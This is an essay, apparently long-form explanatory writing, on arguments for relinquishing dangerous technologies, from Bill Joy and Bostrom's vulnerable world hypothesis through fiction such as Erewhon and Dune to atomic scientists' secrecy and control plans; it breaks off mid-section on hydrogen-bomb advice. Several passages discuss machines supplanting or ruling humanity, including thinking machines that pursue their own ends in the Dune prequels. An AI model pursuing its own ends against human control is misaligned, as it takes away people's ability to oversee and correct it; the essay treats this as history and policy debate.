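# Arguments for giving up dangerous technologies, from Bill Joy's 2000 essay to the vulnerable world hypothesis

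## What it means to give up a technology

Governments mostly regulate a technology after it has arrived and done some harm. Some writers argue that a few technologies are too dangerous to handle this way, and that people should forgo them, or control them tightly, before anyone has built them. Forgoing them is usually called relinquishment, which means deciding in advance not to develop a technology or not to pursue the knowledge that leads to it.

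The best-known plea for relinquishment came from Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) feared what genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) would let small groups do, and called relinquishment "the only realistic alternative" he could see. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) saw only limited promise in restricting technological development. He looked instead to global governance and to preventive policing, meaning a state's ability to detect and stop a forbidden act before it happens. Both thought some inventions could be ruinous, but they disagreed about whether people can hold back from making them, which depends a good deal on what holding back involves.

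### Kinds of restraint

Permanent relinquishment is the strictest kind. The United States gave up developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions, and Joy took that decision as his model. Matthijs Maas, who collected historical cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), uses the word "restraint" only for decisions like this, which have no end date. One of his cases is a ten-gigaton nuclear weapon that the physicist Edward Teller designed but that was never built. It would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

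A moratorium is a halt that ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met. Maas describes one possible condition for artificial intelligence, under which developers would stop until they had overwhelming evidence that someone could align an advanced system with human values and keep it under control. If nobody can ever meet the condition, the moratorium is in effect permanent relinquishment.

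A ban on using a technology does not remove the technology itself. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of blinding lasers. A United Nations protocol of October 1995, in force from July 1998, forbids its parties to use laser weapons designed to blind people. The Red Cross welcomed it as the first time since 1868, when states outlawed exploding bullets, that a weapon had been banned before it was used on the battlefield. Lasers remained legal, and weapons designers went on to produce devices that dazzle people or blind equipment, which may partly avoid the protocol's restrictions. Laws against recreational drugs go further and forbid possession. Sandberg notes that production and use remain widespread after decades of enforcement, while scientific research on the drugs fell drastically. A ban affects researchers more than criminals because researchers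 work openly and depend on funders.

Limiting knowledge can mean leaving a question uninvestigated or keeping the answer secret. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal money for research that created, destroyed or harmed human embryos. Private funders and American states paid for such work instead, and the field continued. In Sandberg's account, secrecy has worked better. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1952, US officials can suppress patents that they judge detrimental to national security, and they have done so for a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Secrecy orders under the act kept inventions out of the public domain and reduced later work along the same lines, even after officials lifted the orders. But American export controls on strong encryption largely failed in the 1990s, because anyone could copy an algorithm and carry it abroad. Secrecy also doesn't protect against people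 who can work out the answer for themselves.

The mildest kind of restraint concerns the order and timing of technologies. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Even someone who believes that every possible invention will arrive eventually can accept this, because it still matters which arrives first. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. Quantum computers, once fully developed, will be able to break nearly all the codes now in use, so cryptographers are racing to put resistant codes in place first. He also imagines a history in which people still made long sea voyages but developed vaccines beforehand, which could have spared the Americas their great epidemics.

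### Dual use, replicators and two sizes of catastrophe

Dual-use research produces results with both beneficial and destructive uses. Companies that make DNA to order supply ordinary laboratories, but they could also supply someone assembling a pathogen. Sometimes nobody notices the second use. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and drew on it when designing the stealth bomber.

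Joy thought dual use made genetics, nanotechnology and robotics harder to control than nuclear technology. Civilian and military work could be separated reasonably well in the nuclear case, he thought, but not in the newer fields. He concluded that the harder it is for inspectors to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it will be for them to verify that anyone has stopped.

A replicator is a machine or organism that makes copies of itself, so one release can grow without further human action. Bacteria are replicators, and Joy also worried about robots and nanoscale machines that nobody had built. As he put it, a bomb goes off only once, but one robot can become many. If a replicator copies itself every hour, and every copy does the same, there will be more than a billion after thirty hours, provided that nothing stops or starves them. A small accident with most dangerous things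 does little harm, but a small accident with a replicator can do great harm.

Writers in this field also distinguish global catastrophes from existential ones. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Bostrom's 2019 paper mostly uses a lower bar, which he calls the devastation of civilization, meaning an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from such an event, but Bostrom thinks the loss would still be large enough to justify measures that people would otherwise reject. He also counts a permanent end to invention as an existential catastrophe, because humanity could lose its potential that way. Anyone who reasons in his terms can therefore argue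 for giving up particular technologies, but not technology as a whole.

### The argument in four premises

The case for forgoing a technology, as Joy and later writers make it, comes down to this:

1. A technology that people could develop could cause a catastrophe.
2. Once it exists, nobody can recall it or reliably defend against it.
3. The harm to be expected from it outweighs the benefits that people would lose by going without it.
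4. Enough people can forgo it, and can do so in time.

Therefore people should forgo it.

The argument for relinquishment depends on all four premises. Someone who accepts the first three but rejects the fourth has reason to be frightened but not to propose relinquishment, which is roughly how Bostrom arrived at policing and governance.

A critic can deny the first premise by arguing that the technology will not work, or will not do the harm feared. In 1942, for example, Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations indicated that it would not, and the first atomic test, in 1945, confirmed this.

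To deny the second premise is to hold that defences will keep up with the danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains a simple model in which they do better the faster science moves. Large organisations, which do the defending, command all existing capabilities. Small groups, which do the attacking, command only what large organisations had T years earlier. If capabilities grow at a rate g each year, and if a share s of them is protective and a share o offensive, then the ratio of defence to attack is

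(s/o) × (1 + g)^T

Take a lag of 20 years. At 2 per cent growth the last factor is about 1.5, and at 4 per cent it is about 2.2, so faster science widens the defenders' lead even where most discoveries favour attack. The model also allows for a technology such as artificial intelligence that hands small groups a fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise lack. The ratio then becomes

s / (o × [(1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x])

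When x is one half, the advantage at the two growth rates shrinks to about 1.2 and 1.4. When x is 1, the advantage disappears and the speed of science makes no difference. Joy feared something close to this, because he expected knowledge alone to be enough to use dangerous technologies, without rare materials or large facilities. The model also counts only the total number of capabilities, but even a thousand protective inventions are of little use against a pathogen that none of them stops.

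The third premise fails if the technology's benefits, including any protection it gives against other dangers, exceed its expected harm. Much depends on what people can learn by waiting. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's economic model (*Technology Speed Limits*, 2026), a technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. A firm can scale it up but never back down. People can learn about it by using it more widely, which risks an irreversible mistake, or by waiting, which postpones the gains.

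As an invented example, suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe. It yields a benefit of 10 a year if safe and a harm of 50 a year if not, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Starting at once gives an expected total of 40 over ten years. Waiting one year gives 81 if we learn in that year whether the technology is safe, and 36 if we learn nothing. Permanent relinquishment gives zero.

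Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator overseeing a firm that may know more than the regulator does and may care less about harm to others. They prove that the regulator's best safeguard is to cap how far the firm can scale up in each period, and to revise the cap as evidence comes in. Permanent relinquishment would mean holding the cap at zero whatever anyone learned, and only someone sure that no discovery could change the verdict would choose that. This is a reason to prefer moratoria to permanent renunciation. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that harm starts at zero and rises smoothly with scale. A replicator does not fit this assumption, because its first release might do all the damage, so no one could safely learn about it by starting small.

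One objection to the fourth premise is that somebody will go ahead even if most people hold back. Sandberg discusses a strong version of this objection, Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture": unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg also reviews past bans and finds that they can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities (as nuclear weapons do), when few people want it (as with human reproductive cloning), or when a single authority decides. Bans tend to fail when someone can develop the technology cheaply in a small space, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties have a say. None of the bans he reviewed was completely effective, and he expects that somebody will sooner or later develop "lightweight" deadly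 technologies regardless of the law.

Maas reads the record more hopefully. By his count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. He suspects that historians undercount such cases because arms races are more memorable than weapons that were never built. He also admits that motives are hard to establish. In some cases officials thought that the technology would not work or would cost too much, and in others the cause seems to have been political instability, infighting within institutions or diplomatic haggling. Only a few seem to reflect real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public opinion. Only those few bear on the fourth premise, since it is easy to give up something one does not want. The research group AI Impacts looks for technologies that were not pursued despite strong incentives. *Incentivized technologies not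 pursued* lists geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, which large countries have not pursued although it might be worth between one and ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century.

This record is more reassuring for some technologies than for others. A ban on nuclear weapons still achieves most of its purpose if a few states evade it, but a ban on a lethal replicator may achieve nothing if even one laboratory does. The record therefore gives the fourth premise fair support for dangerous technologies that require a factory, but very little for those that require only a laboratory bench and some knowledge, the kind that worried Joy most.

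### The main figures

The debate has a small recurring cast, listed here by the date at which each person enters it.

| Date | Person | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Leo Szilard | Physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction |
| 1940s | J. Robert Oppenheimer | Physicist who led the Los Alamos laboratory, where the first atomic bombs took shape |
| 1986 | Eric Drexler | Author of *Engines of Creation*, a book on nanotechnology |
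| 1995 | Theodore Kaczynski | The "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and whose manifesto two American newspapers printed under duress |
| 1996 | John Leslie | Philosopher, author of *The End of the World* |
| 1999 | Ray Kurzweil | Inventor, author of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* |
| 2000 | Bill Joy | Computer engineer, author of the *Wired* essay on relinquishment |
| 2002 | Nick Bostrom | Philosopher, author of an essay on existential risks in 2002 and of the vulnerable world paper in 2019 |
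| 2003 | Martin Rees | British astronomer, author of *Our Final Century* |

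## Forbidden machines and hidden knowledge in fiction, from Erewhon to Dune

### Samuel Butler's machines

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, argued that people should destroy every machine they had. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", appeared in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June. This was less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species* and seventy years before Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

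Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. He argued that people shape machines by keeping and improving the most useful ones, much as natural selection shapes animals. His example was the watch, which had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines were changing far faster than animals or plants, so he expected them to overtake their makers, who would end up as well-kept domestic animals. He called for "war to the death" against all machinery and a return to humanity's primeval condition. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he said, the objection only proved that people were already slaves. He thus turned the objection into another reason for alarm, but he didn't explain how people could carry out the plan.

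Butler was not quite alone in writing about machines that reproduce and evolve. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, counts at least three authors who did so at length in the two decades after 1860.

Samuel Butler rewrote his 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines" twice, and it grew into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator crosses a mountain range into an unknown country whose technology is at about the level of twelfth- or thirteenth-century Europe. A magistrate finds a watch on him, takes him to a museum full of broken steam engines and old clocks, and confiscates the watch. The narrator later learns that a book had persuaded the country to destroy its machines some five hundred years earlier, and he translates the book.

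The Erewhonian author argues that machines may yet become conscious, even though they have hardly any consciousness now. Anyone who saw the young earth, a hot ball without plants or animals, would have thought it impossible for conscious beings to come out of it, yet they did. He adds that conscious beings have existed for perhaps twenty million years, whereas machines have progressed enormously in the last thousand. He fears this pace of change rather than any existing machine, and he wants people to check it while they still can, even if that means destroying advanced machines that are harmless in themselves.

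Much of his book answers objections. One is that machines will always be servants, because people discard any machine that stops being useful. He replies that machines gain their power by serving, since people come to depend on them so heavily that if humanity lost every tool and all knowledge of mechanics, it would die out in six weeks. To the objection that machines cannot reproduce, he answers that they need people just as red clover needs the bumblebee, and nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. Others object that an engine has no will, since it must run when the steam is up, while its driver can stop it whenever he likes. The author answers that the driver's actions also have causes, chiefly the food and warmth that his employers provide.

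Some Erewhonians accept all this and do not mind. They expect the change to take ten thousand years or more, and the machines to treat people kindly because they will need them. The author has no real argument against this view. He says he has nothing in common with people who hold it, and that he shrinks in horror from the thought that anything could supersede his race. His case that the harm outweighs the lost benefits therefore rests on a feeling he trusts his readers to share.

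He admits that suddenly ending steam power would be like doubling the population without growing more food, and that anarchy would follow. He therefore asks for less than Butler had in 1863, proposing that the country halt mechanical progress and destroy the improvements of the last three hundred years, though he would have preferred five hundred.

Only one writer in Erewhon published a serious reply. He argued that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, machines are part of humanity, so they cannot supplant it, and destroying them would be a kind of amputation. The one serious danger he saw was that machines would soften competition and let the human body degenerate. He also noticed that the rich have more of these limbs than the poor, and proposed classifying people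 by their horsepower.

In *Erewhon*, the opponents of machines won, and the parties agreed to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. They settled on that period after several years of arguing over whether to spare a kind of mangle (a laundry press) that washerwomen used a great deal. They finally judged it dangerous, and the cut-off was just early enough to include it. A cut-off date is easy to apply but a poor guide to which machines are dangerous.

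A civil war followed, which reportedly halved the population. The anti-machinists fought with every modern weapon available and invented several new ones. Once they had won, they exterminated the opposition, wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the books on mechanics. About three hundred years later, when passions had cooled, antiquaries began to recover the knowledge, collecting fragments and writing treatises on what each machine had done. The ban still holds when the narrator arrives, and the magistrates who enforce it have little to do, because only a lunatic would think of using the machines again. A real country with neighbours would find such a ban much harder to maintain.

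### Was Butler joking?

Some reviewers took these chapters as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd, which dismayed Butler. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the theory that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". In the novel he wanted to show how plausible a clever writer can make an absurd claim, and his target was "Butler's analogy", meaning *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler. According to the letter's editors, Joseph Butler argued from similarities between nature and the Bible's account of divine government that God had created both. Samuel Butler had concealed his target partly because the novel already contained as much heterodoxy as he dared to print, and partly because an explanation would have spoiled the joke.

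Butler repeated the denial publicly in the preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872, and hinted at the other book without naming it. In a later letter to Darwin, he again insisted that he had intended "no villainy by the machines". He admired Darwin and had an obvious motive to placate him, but he gave the same account in public and in private.

Butler seems to have taken the losing side of the Erewhonian debate more seriously. In a 1901 preface, he recalled writing a second article for *The Press* that treated machines from a different point of view. That article was the source of the argument about limbs, and it led him to a theory of life that he still thought "quite sound".

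Butler's own criticism of the anti-machine argument is fair, whether or not he meant it seriously. The Erewhonian author reasons by analogy from molluscs, clover and bees. Such analogies can show that machines might one day reproduce or become conscious, but not how likely that is.

### A physicist in hiding

A whole country gives up its machines in Erewhon, but in Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Physicists* (1962) one man tries to keep a discovery secret alone. Johann Wilhelm Möbius is a brilliant physicist who foresees what governments would do with his theories. He has abandoned his career and family and lived for years in a private asylum, pretending that King Solomon appears to him. Two fellow patients who claim to be Newton and Einstein are really physicists working for rival intelligence services, and each wants to recruit him. All three have murdered nurses to protect their secrets.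 Möbius tells the agents that he has burned his manuscripts, and he persuades them that physicists like themselves belong in the asylum, where their knowledge can do no harm.

He is too late, because the director of the asylum, Mathilde von Zahnd, copied the manuscripts before he burned them and has built an industrial empire on what they contain. She is also the only person in the play who is really mad, since she believes that Solomon speaks to her. She locks the three men in permanently.

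Möbius is the only enforcer of his own ban. He gives up his family and his freedom for it, and he kills a nurse who loves him. The ban fails because it binds nobody else. Anyone who has seen the theories can use them, and another physicist could in time work them out. Secrecy makes this worse because nobody outside the asylum knows that there is a danger to guard against. If he had published, governments and other scientists could at least have tried to agree on controls. Dürrenmatt concludes in the notes he printed with the play that what concerns everyone can be solved only by everyone, and that an individual who tries to solve it alone must fail.

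The plot does not quite prove that, because Dürrenmatt chose the outcome. He also wrote in those notes that a story is finished only when it has taken its worst possible turn. A less unlucky physicist might have kept the secret for decades, which could help a great deal if others used the time to prepare. Möbius also did the research and wrote it down before he tried to take it back. If he had never pursued the theories, von Zahnd could not have stolen them, but another physicist could still have made the same discoveries.

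### The Butlerian Jihad

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) takes place in a distant future without computers. Some ten thousand years before the story opens, people rose against computers, thinking machines and conscious robots in a holy war called the Butlerian Jihad, or the Great Revolt. It left behind the commandment "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a man's mind." The war's name recalls Samuel Butler, but the novel does not explain it. Tim O'Reilly's study *Frank Herbert* suggests that the idea of the jihad may have come from the fear of computers in Herbert's own society.

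Herbert gives the motive in an early scene. A Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, an order of women with exacting mental and physical training, tells the young hero that people once turned their thinking over to machines, hoping this would make them free. Instead, she says, other people used machines to enslave them.

O'Reilly quotes a 1968 newspaper article in which Herbert imagined a similar revolt, as historians might describe it in 2068. In it, people use a store of computer data to persecute anyone who disagrees with the majority, until a bloody uprising destroys most of the computers. The article came three years after the novel, so it is weak evidence of where the idea began, but its villains are also people who use machines against others. Herbert added another motive in a later novel, *God Emperor of Dune*, where the emperor Leto II complains that machines had usurped people's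 sense of beauty and their judgement.

Herbert's own novels refer to the Jihad only in passing, as SlashFilm's *What Happened To The Thinking Machines In The Dune Universe* points out. His son Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson told the full story of the war in prequels, beginning with *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002). In that book, the last free humans fight thinking machines that rule much of the universe. A later volume ends with the defeat of the armies of Omnius, the machines' leader.

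The two versions of the Jihad support different policies. If the danger is that a few people will use machines to dominate the rest, a ban is one remedy, but people could also break up the monopoly or spread the machines widely enough that nobody has an overwhelming advantage. Neither alternative would help against machines that pursue their own ends, because more owners could then lose control of them. Someone who cites the Jihad in favour of a ban therefore needs to say which version they mean.

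In Herbert's version, religion enforces the ban. His appendix on the religions of the *Dune* universe describes two generations of chaos, after which religious leaders whose followers had "spilled the blood of billions" began to meet and draw up common doctrine. The commandment became part of their scripture. The Reverend Mother says it should have been worded to forbid machines that "counterfeit a human mind", but she does not explain how to tell a counterfeit from an ordinary calculating aid.

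In Herbert's *Dune*, trained people replace the machines. Mentats are human computers who store vast amounts of data and calculate probabilities. The navigators of the Spacing Guild steer starships using higher mathematics and melange, a drug that gives them a limited view of the future. The Bene Gesserit train perception and self-control. The Reverend Mother considers the revolt against the machines a success because it took away a crutch and forced human minds to develop.

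But the ban does not bring the freedom she says people had wanted. An emperor and noble houses rule the planets, the Guild monopolizes travel between the stars, and everyone depends on a drug mined on one desert world. Power has passed from those who owned machines to those who control the trained specialists and the drug. The ban itself holds fairly well for ten thousand years, although the engineers of the planet Ix sell devices that seem to comply with it but sometimes come close to breaking it. The substitutes for machines probably help the ban last. People who can hire a Mentat have less reason to build a computer, whereas the Erewhonians had to do without.

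### What the debate took from fiction

In his 2000 essay, Joy drew on two novels about catastrophes rather than bans. One is Herbert's *The White Plague* (1982), in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, makes and releases a contagious disease. Joy used the title as his name for what he feared from genetic engineering. The other is Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* (1963), in which a form of ice that stays solid at ordinary temperatures freezes the oceans. Each crystal turns the water it touches into more of the same ice, and Joy compared this to an accident with self-copying machines. The novels gave him vivid examples of what one person or one accident might do, but no evidence that such things were possible and no model of how to prevent them.

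Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* reports that the Reverend Mother's remark in *Dune* about machines and enslavement has been circulating again on social media. The article interprets the Jihad as a revolt against the people who designed and controlled artificial intelligence more than against the technology itself. It also casts doubt on whether Herbert meant the story as a warning at all. Banning the machines let him write about the far future without imagining its computers, and concentrate on people and power.

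## The atomic scientists: secrecy, refusal and international control, 1933–1957

### Szilard's pact of silence

Leo Szilard tried to persuade a whole profession to keep quiet, whereas Dürrenmatt's Möbius hid his discovery alone. In 1933, soon after reaching England as a refugee, Szilard realised that if a particle striking an atom could make it throw out two more, a chain reaction might release enormous energy. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, suspected that Szilard wanted money from his patent, and found secrecy alien to science.

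News that uranium atoms can split, or undergo fission, reached New York in January 1939. Szilard told Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that they should keep their work on it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

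Szilard most wanted to hide any evidence that fission releases neutrons, because a chain reaction is possible only if each fission releases more than one. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that American physicists were discussing whether to withhold such findings. He said he would cable if they decided to. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published the result that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent off their own papers the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to go along with the majority.

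At the end of March Szilard's group proposed that physicists continue to send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that editors delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists and a rival team in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr joined too, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

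Joliot refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as he knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. His laboratory might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. The secret already seemed lost, because an American news release had wrongly reported that the Washington team had made his discovery before him. In a letter from later that April, included in his correspondence with Szilard, Joliot accepted the principle of an agreement but said it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the question.

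On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and this one refusal ended the pact. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began officially supported research.

The next attempt at secrecy went better. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on how a nuclear reactor might work. That spring Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, who oversaw the group at Columbia, took Szilard's side. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, abandoned carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course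 of the war. In May Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting the element now called plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb.

In June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the process Turner had predicted. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was by then asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. He promised authors that their papers would eventually be published, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement.

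France was collapsing as Breit wrote his letters, and physicists who would have objected six months earlier now felt that they were practically at war. His scheme was also practical. Nearly all important American physics papers went through a few journals, so he mainly needed their editors' consent, not every author's. Authors also kept credit for their work. But secrecy could only delay the bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in Britain that spring that a bomb was feasible. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed why, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project. The American physicists were in any case trying to keep the bomb from Hitler, and many of them went on to build it.

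### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which, if well founded, would have been a reason to stop altogether. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, soon judged the worry groundless. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a year after the first test.

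Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to react. For a fire to spread through the air, the heated air would have to gain energy from these reactions faster than it lost it as radiation. Konopinski and his co-authors deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts very readily, and compared the gain with the loss over a wide range of temperatures. The loss was always greater, so any burning should die out. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they also called the argument complex, noted that it lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and recommended further work.

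The often-repeated "three in a million" chance of disaster comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, not from this report. Buck had interviewed Arthur Compton, the head of the wartime laboratory at Chicago. In her account, about three in a million was the highest chance of destroying the earth that Compton would accept, and the calculations put the chance slightly lower. Bethe later said there had been no such probability to calculate, because the physics ruled ignition out.

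Compton's limit was less cautious than it sounds. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. A handful of people accepted that risk for everyone else, who did not know about it.

### Rotblat's departure and the Franck Report

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, joined the bomb project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, say over dinner that the bomb project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up its own bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, according to Holdren's *Retrospective*.

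In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 memoir, Rotblat recalls why others stayed. Most often they said they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought all of these were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He was recalling this after forty years and had reason to compare himself favourably with those who stayed, but he admitted that he might act in the same way again in a similar situation.

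His departure made no difference to the bomb, because the project could replace one physicist. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Other scientists did not know his real reason, so they could not follow his example.

Seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, tried to influence the government from within. On 1 June 1945, a committee of senior officials and advisers recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Ten days later the Chicago group, chaired by James Franck, argued against this, though it did not ask the government to stop making bombs. Its members wanted to prevent an arms race, and they thought a surprise attack would make other countries distrust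 any American proposal for control.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that the United States could not protect itself by secrecy. Scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts, and the Soviet Union was unlikely to lack uranium, since it covered a fifth of the earth's land. Having more bombs than an enemy would not help much either, because the enemy could strike first. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If international control seemed unlikely, they preferred to delay even a demonstration, so that the arms race would start later and the United States would enter it further ahead.

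The Franck Report suggested that an international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could make bombs, though this would also prevent large-scale nuclear power. Alternatively, the board could allow unlimited production and keep account of every pound of uranium mined.

In June 1945, a panel of four leading physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, told the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Franck's group had expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, which supports what the group said about secrecy. Nobody can tell whether a demonstration would have made agreement on international control easier, especially as Stalin already knew about the project from spies.

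### An authority that owns the dangerous steps

In January 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, how to control atomic energy. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under-secretary who headed the committee above them. The consultants rejected a suggestion to abandon the whole subject and outlaw further research. They thought policing could not eliminate curiosity, and they did not want to lose the benefits for medicine, research and power.

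They also rejected the obvious alternative, in which countries would admit inspectors and promise not to make bombs. Much of the work is the same whether a country wants electricity or weapons, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions. One plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they were watching. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

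They proposed taking the dangerous steps out of national control. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits. It would run the mines, the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials and run small research reactors. Later they could also run power reactors on fuel "denatured" by mixing in other isotopes, which would make it hard to use in a bomb. A country that diverted fuel from one of these power reactors might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons.

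Under the plan, only the Authority could legally mine uranium, so inspectors could treat any other uranium mine as a warning without having to guess its owner's motives. The consultants proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries rather than relying on it to defend them by force. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar facilities of their own and could respond. The plan did not depend on permanent good faith, because it would give other countries time to react to a violation.

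The plan was possible because a bomb needs uranium, which occurs in high concentrations only under special geological conditions. The consultants conceded that control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Bostrom later used a similar possibility to imagine nuclear bombs that were easy to make. The consultants also admitted that new methods might make denatured material usable in weapons. Joy later treated their plan as a form of relinquishment, since countries would have given up nuclear weapons work to an international agency.

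Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but added swift and certain punishment for violators, and he insisted that no country could use its veto to escape punishment. Otherwise the Soviet Union, as a permanent member of the Security Council, could have vetoed action against itself. The consultants had relied less on punishment. Under their plan, a seizure would warn other countries, which could then act alone or together, whether or not the Council agreed.

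On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty to ban making or using atomic weapons and to destroy existing ones within three months. The United States wanted working controls before it gave up its bombs, whereas the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Gromyko rejected Baruch's plan on 24 July. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to Moscow, points out that decisions under the plan would have been made by majority vote outside the Council's control, and that the United States could count on a majority.

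Baruch's terms made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse, but a softer plan would probably have failed too. The consultants' plan would have let foreign geologists survey Soviet territory while the United States kept making bombs for an unspecified period. Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations carefully without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The consultants' plan could have warned the world of cheating once it was running, but it gave neither side a safe way to start.

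### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test of August 1949, Teller and others called for an urgent effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy by fusing light nuclei and has no obvious upper limit to its power. The US Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers, chaired by Oppenheimer. On 30 October, all eight members present advised against the effort, even though they thought a concerted programme had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

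They disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six members, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wrote that the United States should never produce it. They said it could destroy so large an area that it might become a weapon of genocide, and that the United States could set an example that limited war by holding back. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they argued, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

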